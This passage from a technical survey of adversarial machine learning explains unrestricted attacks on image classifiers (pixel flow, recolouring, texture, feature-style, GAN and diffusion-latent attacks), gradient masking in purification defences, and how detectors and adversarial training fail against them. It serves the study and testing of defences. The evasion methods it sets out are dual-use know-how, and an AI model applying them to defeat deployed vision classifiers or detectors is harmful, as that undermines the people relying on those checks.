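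TARO-2 scored only 69.21% at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is concerning because this is usually the easier test and the other purifiers in the comparison all did better on it than on the L∞ test. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that L2 attacks spread smoother changes across the image, which TARO removes less well. Alternatively, the L∞ attack may have been too weak, since it ran for only 20 iterations and used a one-step approximation in place of the gradient through the whole purifier. Adding a term that penalises disagreement between the two estimates raised the L2 score to 88.99%, but the attack used for that figure may also have been too weak.

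### The hidden gradient inside the purifier

A purifier that optimises is harder to attack correctly. Suppose each round moves the image $z_t$ by a step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of an objective $R$. The derivative of one round is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2 R(z_t)$$

where $I$ is the identity and $\nabla^2R$ contains second derivatives. By default, the PyTorch library treats the inner gradient as a constant and drops the second term. Only $I$ remains, so a tester who intends to use exact gradients has unknowingly run BPDA with $g(x)=x$.

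Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that adjusts images using CLIP or a diffusion model. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. With the second derivatives restored, both fell to 0%.

A related problem affects *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which hides parts of an image, uses a network to reconstruct them, and adjusts the pixels to reduce the reconstruction error. Its best version scored 62.13% under 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per gradient, while DiffPure scored 42.20%. But each adjustment uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign function, like rounding, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The main evaluation used exact gradients, so an attacker who replaced the sign with a smooth function might do considerably better.

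### TARO under stricter tests

Wesego and Rooshenas checked their own purifier for this kind of mistake. TARO normally treats its target as fixed while it updates the image, which could block an attacker's gradient. Removing that feature lowered TARO-3's accuracy only slightly, from 88.57% to 87.13%. They also ran AutoAttack with EOT on 128 images, using the full optimisation instead of the one-step approximation. The table compares the results with those of the earlier PGD test. Score-Opt-O and AAOpt are older purifiers that optimise the image using a single noise level at a time.

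| Purifier | PGD, one-step approximation | AutoAttack, full optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Plain TARO-2 lost 17 points and fell slightly behind Score-Opt-O, so the one-step approximation had made it look more robust than it was. Because the test used only 128 images, plain TARO-2's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 79%. Even the low end is far above DiffPure's results under exact gradients.

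TARO-2-AA, which combines TARO with AAOpt, held its score. AAOpt uses a second model to detect whether the difference between the input and the purified image looks like an attack. That model was trained on attack images, so the defence no longer relies only on what was learned from clean images, and it may protect less well against changes unlike those in the training set. Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge this dependence on training attacks as a limitation of AAOpt.

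These are the best results for purification so far, and they are much better tested than DiffPure's were in 2022, but they are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. AutoAttack can be weaker than PGD against a randomised defence. Dou and colleagues' best purifier scored 75.83% under AutoAttack with full gradients but 62.13% under their longer PGD attack. A similar PGD attack through TARO's full optimisation, on many more images, would test its 87.50% figure more reliably.

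Such a test would take a lot of computation, as does the defence. Five rounds of TARO-2 take 1.38 seconds for 128 small images on a data-centre graphics card. The main tests purified each image 20 times, with 20 rounds each time, which would take about 0.9 seconds per image if the time grows in proportion to the total number of rounds.

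## How attacks leave the norm ball

Nearly every attack described so far changes pixel values directly and keeps each change small. An attacker can instead adjust a set of controls, such as how far each part of the picture moves or how its colours shift, and let a program turn those controls into pixels. Write $u$ for the controls and $G(x,u)$ for the image they produce from $x$. The attacker looks for

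$$\min_{u\in U}\;L\big(f(G(x,u)),\,t\big)$$

where the loss $L$ is small when the classifier $f$ outputs the wrong label $t$. Targeted PGD fits this form, with $u$ as the list of pixel changes, $G(x,u)=x+u$ and $U$ as the norm ball. In a non-norm attack, $G$ might be a warp, a colouring program or an image generator, and a slight turn of one control can change every pixel by a large amount.

Almost all of these attacks limit something, although researchers usually call them "unrestricted". Some set a hard limit on the parameters they adjust. Others add a penalty that discourages large changes without forbidding them, or stop the search before the picture has changed much. Only a hard limit defines a fixed set of allowed images that a defence can be robust against. With a penalty or a stopping rule, a tester can report only how one particular search performed.

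| Attack | What the attacker controls | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Where each pixel takes its value from | A penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently |
| Colour | Hints given to a colouring network | Fixed lightness and the network's training |
| Texture | Pixels, pulled towards another image's texture | A small number of search steps |
| Style | Mean and spread of a network's feature channels | A hard limit on each channel |
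| GAN | The generator's latent code | A penalty, or a few small steps |
| Diffusion | The latent image during denoising | A limit on each step, or a penalty on visible difference |

### Altered images and generated ones

Most of these attacks start from a photograph whose label is known. Some produce a new picture from nothing, and the two cases need different definitions. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a very wide one. If $\mathcal O$ is the set of images that look realistic to people and $o(x)$ is the label people would give, an unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

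$$\{x\in\mathcal O : o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

This covers generated images, but it also covers every ordinary classifier mistake, including a misclassified photograph that nobody altered.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attack images on people, proposed a narrower definition. It starts from an original image $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that no pixel norm defines and obtains $x'$. Let $o(x)$ now be the label that people most often give $x$, and $R_H(x)$ their rating of how modified the image looks. The altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

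- People's most common label stays the same: $o(x')=o(x)$.
- The classifier disagrees with it: $f(x')\neq o(x')$.
- The image looks no more modified than real ones do, within a tolerance $\Delta$: $|\mathbb E[R_H(x')]-\mathbb E[R_H(x)]|\le\Delta$.

Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.2 in their study. If people gave real photographs an average rating of 2.0, the attack images could average up to 2.2. The attack images are compared with the collection that the originals came from, so an attack on old, badly lit photographs may produce images that look old and badly lit.

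The third condition is stricter than the usual idea of an adversarial example. A photo of a dog obviously tinted green would not count, even though people still see a dog and a classifier that calls it a frog has failed. The definition also excludes images generated from scratch, because they have no original that the classifier labelled correctly. It includes attacks that set a norm limit on a latent code, if the resulting pixel changes have no such limit.

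### Moving pixels

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard flow attack. It gives every pixel $i$ of the new image a displacement $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$, which points to the place in the original where that pixel takes its value. The place usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four nearest ones:

$$x'_i=\sum_{q\in N(u,v)} x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)(1-|v-v_q|)$$

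Here $(u,v)$ is the source position and $N(u,v)$ contains its four neighbours. The weights sum to 1, so each new value lies within the range of the neighbours' values. Moving a pixel changes nothing in a flat patch of sky, where all four neighbours are the same, but even a tiny movement can change its value substantially at an edge. If the value jumps from 50 to 200 between two neighbouring pixels, a displacement of a tenth of a pixel turns the 50 into 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 65. This change of 15 brightness steps is nearly twice the usual L∞ budget, though the movement is too small to notice.

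The blending formula has usable gradients, so the attacker can search over all the displacements at once. The search minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} z_j(x')-z_t(x'),\;0\Big)+\tau\sum_p\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

The first term comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack and reaches zero when the target class $t$ has the highest raw score. The second, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels' movements. Xiao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05 and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The attack made two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers predict the target class on 98.8% and 99.6% of images.

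Total variation limits how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ, but not how far the pixels move. If two neighbours both move one pixel to the right, the penalty between them is zero. If one moves right and the other moves down, it is √2. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a field with the same displacement everywhere has zero total variation, so the attack could shift the whole picture sideways without penalty. In practice, the attack seems to make much more local changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that it tends to shuffle pixels within particular regions, whatever the value of $\tau$, and does not bend the object's overall shape. The paper also describes a version with a hard limit on the size of the displacements, which gives testers a defined set of warps.

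### Changing colours

The simplest colour attack applies one random colour change to the whole picture and tries another if the classifier's label hasn't changed. A more capable attack chooses colours region by region. *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes one such attack, cAdv, built on a network that colours black-and-white photographs.

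The colouring network takes the lightness of every pixel, a few colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply. It fills in the rest. The attack keeps the lightness and the network's weights fixed, and adjusts the hints $X_{ab}$ and the mask $M$ together until the classifier outputs the target label:

$$\min_{M,\,X_{ab}}\;J\big(f(F(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big)$$

where $F$ is the colouring network, $X_L$ is the lightness and $J$ is the classification loss. Nothing in this objective penalises a large colour change. What restrains the attack is that the network has learned to produce plausible colours that stop at the edges of objects.

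That restraint can fail where only one colour is plausible, such as on a grey road. Bhattad and colleagues therefore divide each image into eight colour clusters and rank them by the network's uncertainty. This uncertainty is high for an umbrella, which could be almost any colour, and much lower for the road. The attack starts with 50 hints copied from the original image, taken from the clusters with the lowest uncertainty, so that those regions stay close to their original colours while the umbrella's colour can change. Using more clusters keeps the colours closer to the original. The search ends once the classifier assigns the image to the target class and its confidence has stabilised.

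With hints from the four most certain clusters, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average L∞ change was 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 114/255. The changes were smooth and mostly followed object boundaries, so the attack is low-frequency.

They also tried adjusting the network's weights instead of the hints, which removes the restraint almost entirely. The colours became unrealistic. When the target was "golf cart", the picture took on a green tint, and when it was "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue. The classifier had evidently learned to associate grass with golf carts and water with fish.

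### Borrowing texture

The same paper describes tAdv, which pulls an image's texture towards that of another picture. It measures texture with Gram matrices. To get each entry in a matrix, it multiplies the activations of two of a network's feature maps at each position and adds up the results. The entry is large if both features tend to appear in the same places, but it doesn't record where those places are, so the matrix describes texture without layout.

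For a victim image $I_v$ and a texture source $I_t$, the attack changes the pixels of $I_v$ to minimise

$$\alpha\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v)-G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_t)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G^{m,n}(I_v)\big)}+\beta\,J\big(f(I_v),t\big)$$

Each $G^{m,n}$ compares features from adjacent layers $m$ and $n$ of VGG-19, an older image classifier, and $C$ is the number of feature maps in layer $n$. Bhattad and colleagues found that matching features across layers gave more natural results than matching them within one layer.

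The choice of texture source matters more than the formula. A random picture works, but leaves obvious marks. The best source was an image of the target class whose features were already close to the victim's, because the texture then needed to change less. Since the source comes from the target class, its texture is also evidence for the wrong label. The settings were chosen so that the texture term supplies most of the gradient and the classification loss supplies less.

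The objective has no term that keeps the picture recognisable. If the attack keeps running, it turns a photograph into something like a painting, so the main limit on the changes is when it stops. The default is a single round of 14 optimiser steps. A stronger version runs up to three rounds and stops when the classifier's confidence in the target passes 0.9. One round succeeded on 98.0% of images against the ResNet-50, with an average L∞ change of 0.198. The attack's changes are mostly in fine detail, unlike the colour changes.

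### Changing style in feature space

Gram matrices describe style through pairs of features. A simpler description uses only the mean and spread of each feature channel. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) built the best-known style attack on this description in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*. They reasoned that a classifier picks up many secondary features, such as vivid colours or soft outlines, and gives some of them too much weight.

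**The encoder.** The attack passes an image through the first layers of VGG-19, as far as the layer called relu4_1 for ImageNet photographs and relu2_1 for smaller pictures. The output $B$ is a stack of channels, each a grid of $H\times W$ activations. For each channel $c$, the attack computes

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}B_{hwc}\qquad\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(B_{hwc}-\mu_c)^2}$$

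These two numbers are the channel's style. The pattern of highs and lows across the grid is its content.

**The decoder.** The attacker needs a way to turn altered activations back into pixels, and trains a second network, the decoder $D$, to do it. The training data are pairs of images from the same class, for example two photographs of dogs. One, $x_p$, supplies the content and the other, $x_q$, supplies the style. For each channel, the attacker standardises the content image's activations and gives them the other image's mean and spread:

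$$B^{o}_c=\sigma_{q,c}\left(\frac{B^{p}_c-\mu_{p,c}}{\sigma_{p,c}}\right)+\mu_{q,c}$$

The decoder draws an image from $B^o$, and two losses measure the result. The content loss passes the drawn image through the encoder $E$ again and checks whether the requested activations come back:

$$L_{\text{content}}=\|E(D(B^{o}))-B^{o}\|_2$$

The style loss compares the means and spreads of the drawn image with those of $x_q$ at several encoder layers. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Two images of dogs can differ in breed, pose and background as well as style, so the pairs are an imperfect guide to what is inessential. But the method transfers only the means and spreads from one image to the other, and these contain no information about where anything is.

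**The attack.** Both networks now stay fixed. The attacker encodes the image to be attacked and changes each channel's mean and spread separately:

$$B'_{hwc}=e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}\,(B_{hwc}-\mu_c)+e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\,\mu_c$$

If a channel has four activations, 1, 2, 3 and 6, its mean is 3 and the deviations from it are −2, −1, 0 and 3. An attacker who multiplies the deviations by 1.5 and divides the mean by 1.5 changes the deviations to −3, −1.5, 0 and 4.5 and the mean to 2. The new activations are −1, 0.5, 2 and 6.5.

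| | Activations | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviations ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| After | −1, 0.5, 2, 6.5 | 2 | 2.81 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |

The lowest activation is still the lowest, and the gaps between the activations keep the same proportions. Only the two style numbers have changed.

The example also shows why the attack needs the content loss a second time. The layer relu4_1 replaces every negative value with zero, so no real image could produce an activation of −1. The decoder can only produce an image whose features come close to those requested. The search therefore minimises an adversarial loss, which is low when the classifier mislabels $D(B')$, together with a content loss, which is low when $D(B')$ has the features the attacker requested.

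Every $\tau$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which defines an L∞ ball over style settings instead of pixels. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 1.5$, so the attacker can multiply each mean and each spread by anything from 0.67 to 1.5. The worked example therefore reaches this limit. For targeted attacks, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 2$, which allows factors from 0.5 to 2. VGG-19 has 512 channels at relu4_1, so the attacker can adjust 1,024 values, a mean and a spread for each channel. A photograph at the network's usual input size has about 150,000 pixel values.

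PGD's signed steps work badly here because they tend to produce a large content loss. Xu and colleagues instead clip the gradient and pass it to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. They also describe a variant that mixes the styles of several prototype images. The attacker chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the prototypes' means and spreads in each channel, so the style stays within the region the prototypes span.

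Changing only the means mostly affected the background and overall colour tone, while changing only the spreads affected object shape and relative colour. A shallower encoder largely limited the changes to colour, while a deeper one also allowed changes to outlines and textures.

The altered images are far from the originals in pixel distance, but the attack does not cause all of that distance. The table gives the average distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, for attacks on one adversarially trained classifier from each dataset. The middle row shows images that were encoded and decoded without a change of style.

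| | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L∞ | ImageNet, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.51 | 0.06 | 19.5 |
| Decoder alone | 0.19 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 45.0 |
| Style attack | 0.27 | 4.08 | 0.89 | 69.1 |

On ImageNet, redrawing the picture accounts for almost all of the L∞ distance, so that distance is a poor measure of how much the style changed. Redrawing alone hardly lowered the classifiers' accuracy, so the errors come from the change of style.

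Xu and colleagues also report that the distance in feature space was similar to PGD's or smaller. This comparison is of limited use because they standardised every channel before measuring, which removes the mean and standard deviation that the attack changes. If decoding were perfect, the measured distance would be zero however far the style had moved.

### Searching a GAN's latent space

An image generator's latent code offers the attacker a ready-made set of controls, because nearly every code produces a plausible picture if the generator is good. Song and colleagues used a GAN that takes a code $z$ and a class $y$. To make a picture of class $y$ that the classifier labels $t$, they minimised

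$$-\log f\big(t\mid g(z,y)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z^0_i|-\varepsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(y\mid g(z,y)\big)$$

The first term fools the classifier under attack. The last term keeps the picture in class $y$ according to a second classifier $c$, which is part of the GAN. The last term helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues assumed they would.

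The middle term keeps each of the $m$ numbers in the code close to a random starting point $z^0$, and penalises only changes larger than $\varepsilon$. It is there to vary the results, since without it the search might arrive at the same picture every time. Although the term resembles a norm ball, it does not keep the image close to an original photograph, because there isn't one. In one version, the attacker also adds a little optimised pixel noise to the generated image, which combines a latent search with an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

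Nothing guarantees that a generated image has the intended label, so people have to label it. Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers and used the majority answer.

StyleGAN, a later generator, separates broad features from fine ones, which gives an attacker more precise control. It has style variables, which set things like viewpoint, furniture and colour in a picture of a bedroom, and noise variables, which set incidental detail. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, adjusted both with signed gradient steps:

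$$y\leftarrow y-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_y J)\qquad\qquad \eta\leftarrow\eta-\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\eta J)$$

Here $y$ is the style, $\eta$ the noise and $J$ the loss for the wrong label. Even when any wrong label would count as a success, the attack targeted the one to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, because this worked better. StyleGAN's style variables rescale the generator's feature channels, so this attack has much in common with the one that rescales the feature channels of VGG-19.

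Poursaeed and colleagues set no limit on pixel changes, and they limited changes to the latent variables by stopping early. For bedrooms and similar scenes, the step size $\epsilon$ was 0.004 and the attack usually needed 2 to 10 steps, so a style variable usually moved by no more than 0.04. To attack a real photograph, they first searched for style and noise values that reproduced it, then changed those values. Any error in the reproduction becomes part of the attack image.

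That is one of three weaknesses that *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies in Latent-HSJA, a black-box version of this approach. The other two are that the code is short, which leaves few directions to search, and that a generator trained on faces is useless for attacking a road-sign classifier. Latent-HSJA needs fewer than 20,000 queries for a targeted attack, whereas an earlier method needed hundreds of thousands.

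### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models remove much of the third weakness, since a single model can draw almost anything, and they have become the main tool for generative attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys eighteen papers that use them against image classifiers. Most describe attacks that either alter a photograph's latent representation and let the model redraw the image, or push the image towards a wrong label during denoising.

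The first approach uses DDIM, a deterministic form of denoising. Because DDIM adds no fresh noise, the attacker can run it backwards from a photograph to find a noisy latent that denoises to almost the same picture. The attacker then changes this latent slightly and runs the model forwards again. DiffAttack, which is unrelated to the purifier attack of the same name, computes gradients through the denoising steps and adds a term that preserves the picture's structure.

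Other attacks skip denoising. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed code that a separate autoencoder produces. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes the photograph, optimises the code against a substitute classifier while smoothing the code from time to time, and decodes the result. This limits the result to images the decoder can produce, but the attack loses the clean-up that denoising provides.

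The second approach resembles PGD with a diffusion step after each attack step. In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues denoise the image by one step, run PGD on the result within a small L2 ball, and repeat. The size of the ball scales with the noise at that step, so the attack makes its largest changes while the image is still noisy. Later denoising removes changes that look like noise and keeps those that could belong to a natural image.

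Starting from pure noise, this produces a new picture. To alter a given photograph, Chen, Gao and colleagues use a mask $m$ that is close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 elsewhere. After each attack step, they mix in a copy of the original with the same amount of noise:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot \hat x_{t-1}$$

where $\hat x_{t-1}$ is the attacked version and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask keeps the object and leaves the background open to attack. It comes from a map of the regions that the classifier itself relies on, however, so it will protect the wrong part of the picture if the classifier recognises boats by the water around them.

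### Low-frequency changes to a latent

Pan, Chen and colleagues (August 2026), in *IDATA*, combined DDIM-style inversion with a frequency limit. They run a photograph 20 steps into a 50-step diffusion process, then use a wavelet transform to split the latent into slowly and quickly varying parts. The attack changes only the slow part, then denoises and decodes. It maximises a substitute classifier's error while keeping LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a network's features, low. It takes 20 signed steps of 0.01, so no value in the slow part can change by more than 0.2, although the paper doesn't present this as a budget.

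Computing gradients through all the denoising steps normally takes a lot of memory, as it does for attacks on diffusion purifiers. Pan and colleagues made each step exactly reversible, so the program can recompute earlier states instead of storing them. This cut memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the images fooled ten other classifiers 62.7% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for DiffAttack. These rates seem to include images that the classifiers already got wrong, which the definition in *SCOOTER* would exclude. Across all eleven classifiers, these made up 10.6% of the unaltered photographs.

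The paper credits the frequency limit with making the attack transfer better between classifiers, but in its own comparison, adding the limit lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. LPIPS also fell, from 0.159 to 0.138. The limit therefore makes the changes harder to see and the attack slightly weaker, as one would expect from any restriction. A low-frequency change in the latent also does not guarantee a low-frequency change in the image, because the denoiser and decoder may redraw fine texture in response.

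### Querying the target during denoising

The attacks that use a substitute lose strength when the real target differs from it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, published in November, query the target directly. They invert a photograph with DDIM and denoise it again, and at each step they estimate which way to push the latent from the target's output probabilities. One of the six estimators they tried is

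$$\hat g=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x-\eta u_k)}{2q\eta}\,u_k$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of the most likely wrong label and each $u_k$ is a random direction. If a nudge along $u_k$ raises the score and the opposite nudge lowers it, the estimate moves along $u_k$. The attack then takes signed steps, and the total update at that stage can't change any latent value by more than $\varepsilon$.

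That limit applies separately to each denoising step, and the final image has no limit of its own. Over $T$ steps plus the starting latent, the updates alone could add up to $(T+1)\varepsilon$, and the denoiser can amplify or shrink them along the way.

With 720 queries per image, the basic attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack built on substitute models. Its images were also closer to real photographs by a standard statistical measure. However, the comparison gives the basic attack an advantage, because the substitute-based attack needs no queries. The basic attack also makes several hundred similar queries per image, the pattern that stateful detectors are designed to catch.

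A diffusion model can also supply some of the push itself. It normally predicts the noise twice, with and without a text prompt, and exaggerates the difference to follow the prompt more closely. Chen, Cheng and colleagues add a second prompt that names the target's current runner-up label:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{orig}}-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{wrong}}-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

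The three $\epsilon$ terms are the noise predictions with no prompt, the correct label and the wrong label, and $w$ and $s$ set the strength of each guidance term. Adding the wrong label lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the estimator, and required one extra query per step. It may also put real features of the wrong class into the picture, and if people start to see them, the classifier's answer is no longer clearly a mistake. The team's alternative keeps the original prompt and searches for a small change to its numerical representation, which takes more queries but alters the image less.

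The same techniques can protect privacy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters a photograph in a diffusion model's latent space so that vision-language models can't work out where it was taken.

### Generating an attack from a sentence

Some recent attacks need no photograph. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text instruction and looks for an image that matches its meaning but that a classifier gets wrong. Whether an image matches is a matter of human judgement, so the attack needs a substitute for that judgement.

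Their solution is to denoise the same noisy latent twice, once normally and once under attack. The normal run gives an ordinary picture of what the text describes. At every step, the attack clips the other run so that the L2 distance between the two stays below a limit:

$$\|\mathrm{Denoise}_{\text{plain}}(x_t)-\mathrm{Denoise}_{\text{adv}}(x_t)\|_2<\epsilon$$

This gives a generated image something like an original. The attack also has to estimate, while the image is still mostly noise, whether the finished version will fool a classifier. Denoising it completely at every step would be slow, so Hu and colleagues denoise it in one to four large steps to get a rough preview and compute the gradient from that. They also apply the text prompt more strongly in some parts of the image than in others, which leaves the attack more freedom in the background.

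The method extends to three-dimensional objects. The attacker optimises the object's latent code through a renderer, averaging over camera positions so that the object fools the classifier from many angles. EOT averages over random transformations in the same way.

The distance limit keeps the attack image close to the plain picture, but nobody has labelled either image. If the diffusion model did not follow the prompt, both images will show the wrong thing, and the classifier's label may be correct even though it doesn't match the prompt.

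## How defences tuned inside the norm ball fare outside it

If a detector catches 99% of PGD images at 8/255, the result applies only to that attack at that budget. Calling the detector 99% effective against adversarial examples, without naming the attack and budget, overstates the result. Defence papers often state this limit, but their readers forget it. Readers are more likely to overgeneralise results for purification than for most defences, because its usual rationale, that a generative model moves any input back towards natural images, isn't tied to a norm.

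### Detectors and the style attack

Xu and colleagues tested their style attack on two published detectors. The attack didn't use the detectors' scores, so this was a fixed-image test, which normally makes a defence look stronger than it is. The "Odds are Odd" test adds random noise and measures how the classifier's scores shift. The table shows how often it flagged each kind of image.

| Dataset | Clean images flagged | PGD images flagged | Style images flagged |
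|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95% | 99.61% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet | 19.20% | 99.40% | 25.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged style images less often than clean ones. If all 10,000 test photographs yielded an attack image, it caught about four of the attack images. The detector relies on noise pushing an attack image's scores back towards its original class, and noise evidently doesn't do that to style images.

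Some of the drop may come from redrawing the images rather than changing their style. The attack passes every image through a decoder, which could remove fine detail and make the scores steadier under noise. Xu and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers on images redrawn without a change of style, but they report no such control for the detectors.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because the detector tested was not a faithful copy of the original. Roth and colleagues had reported false-positive rates below 2% on ImageNet but hadn't published the settings they used, and the lowest rate Xu and colleagues could reach by tuning was 19.20%. Even so, their version caught nearly all the PGD images while flagging style images only about six percentage points more often than clean ones.

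The second detector, deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), checks whether an image's neighbours at each layer share its label. It flagged 1.95% of style images on one network and 5.42% on another, but it also missed most PGD images, flagging 3.92% and 11.32% on the same networks. Xu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it, and the first network, a copy of the original paper's design, was only 53.93% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Because DkNN caught so few attacks inside the norm ball, the test provides very little evidence about whether a detector that works there would also catch style attacks.

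Both detectors are now obsolete as defences. An adaptive attack defeats "Odds are Odd" even inside the norm ball, and the style result shows that an attacker needn't know the detector exists to evade it.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training has held up better inside the norm ball than any detector, so it is the more interesting defence to test outside it. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, the published version of the same work, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) attacked five hardened classifiers, this time using each classifier's own gradients for both PGD and the style attack. The defences included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness; feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's activations; and PixelDP, which adds random noise to obtain a certified guarantee.

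| Defence | Dataset | Clean | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with domain adaptation | SVHN | 84.84% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| PixelDP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Feature denoising, targeted attack | ImageNet | 61.25% | 42.60% | 11.41% |
| Feature denoising, any wrong label | ImageNet | 61.25% | 12.50% | 1.25% |

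The table shows that these classifiers' robustness doesn't extend to a set of images that the attacker can reach with a fairly modest change of style. This doesn't mean the style attack is several times as strong as PGD, because there is no known way to convert a limit on pixel values into a limit on style, and PGD would also bring accuracy close to zero with a large enough budget.

Testing at several budgets would show whether adversarial training at least delays the collapse in accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran such a test only on an ordinary ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 78% with no change of style to 52% at a factor of 1.1, 23% at 1.2 and 5% at 1.5. They report results for the hardened classifiers at only one budget.

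### Training on attacks from outside the ball

Xu and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, training on the new attack, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained separate classifiers on PGD, texture and style images, then attacked each one in four ways. The colour attack is the simple random one, with up to 100 tries per image. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence.

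| Training images | Clean accuracy | Style | Colour | Texture | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Texture attack | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Style attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The style, texture and PGD attacks each succeeded least often against the classifier trained on that attack. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and gave almost no protection against style changes, and style training gave almost none against PGD. Training on style images did reduce the success of colour shifts. Training on either PGD or texture attacks protected somewhat against the other, plausibly because both work mainly through fine detail. In the paper's results, PGD training was somewhat effective against texture and not against colour, although its appendix describes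 the reverse.

Style training looks much less effective than PGD training, with its own style attack still succeeding 73.3% of the time, but the style-trained classifier faced a harder test. It had trained on 400-step attacks and was tested on 2,000-step ones, whereas the PGD-trained classifier had trained at 8/255 and was tested at only 4/255. The style-trained classifier also made a quarter as many passes through the data during training. Increasing the number of attack steps used in style training from 50 to 200 lowered the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but further increases didn't help. A deeper network lowered the rate to 66.4%.

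Poursaeed and colleagues got better results by training on images from their StyleGAN attack, which raised accuracy on attack images from 0% to 78.4% for scenes and to 83.6% for faces. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% for scenes, whereas norm-bounded training usually lowers it. To keep out unrealistic images, they used only attack images that had fooled the classifier within ten steps. However, the description suggests that the original and retrained classifiers were tested on the same attack images. If so, a fresh attack on the retrained classifier would probably fool it more often.

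### Compression and squeezing against colour and texture

A smooth colour change should survive JPEG compression better than pixel noise, because JPEG mostly discards fine detail. Bhattad and colleagues tested this by making targeted attack images against a ResNet-50, then compressing them with JPEG or applying the filters used in feature squeezing. They used the filters to clean the images, not to detect attacks. The attacks fooled the unprotected network on nearly every image. The table gives the share still misclassified after this processing.

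| Defence | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 75 | 12.7% | 11.5% | 32.9% | 42.6% |
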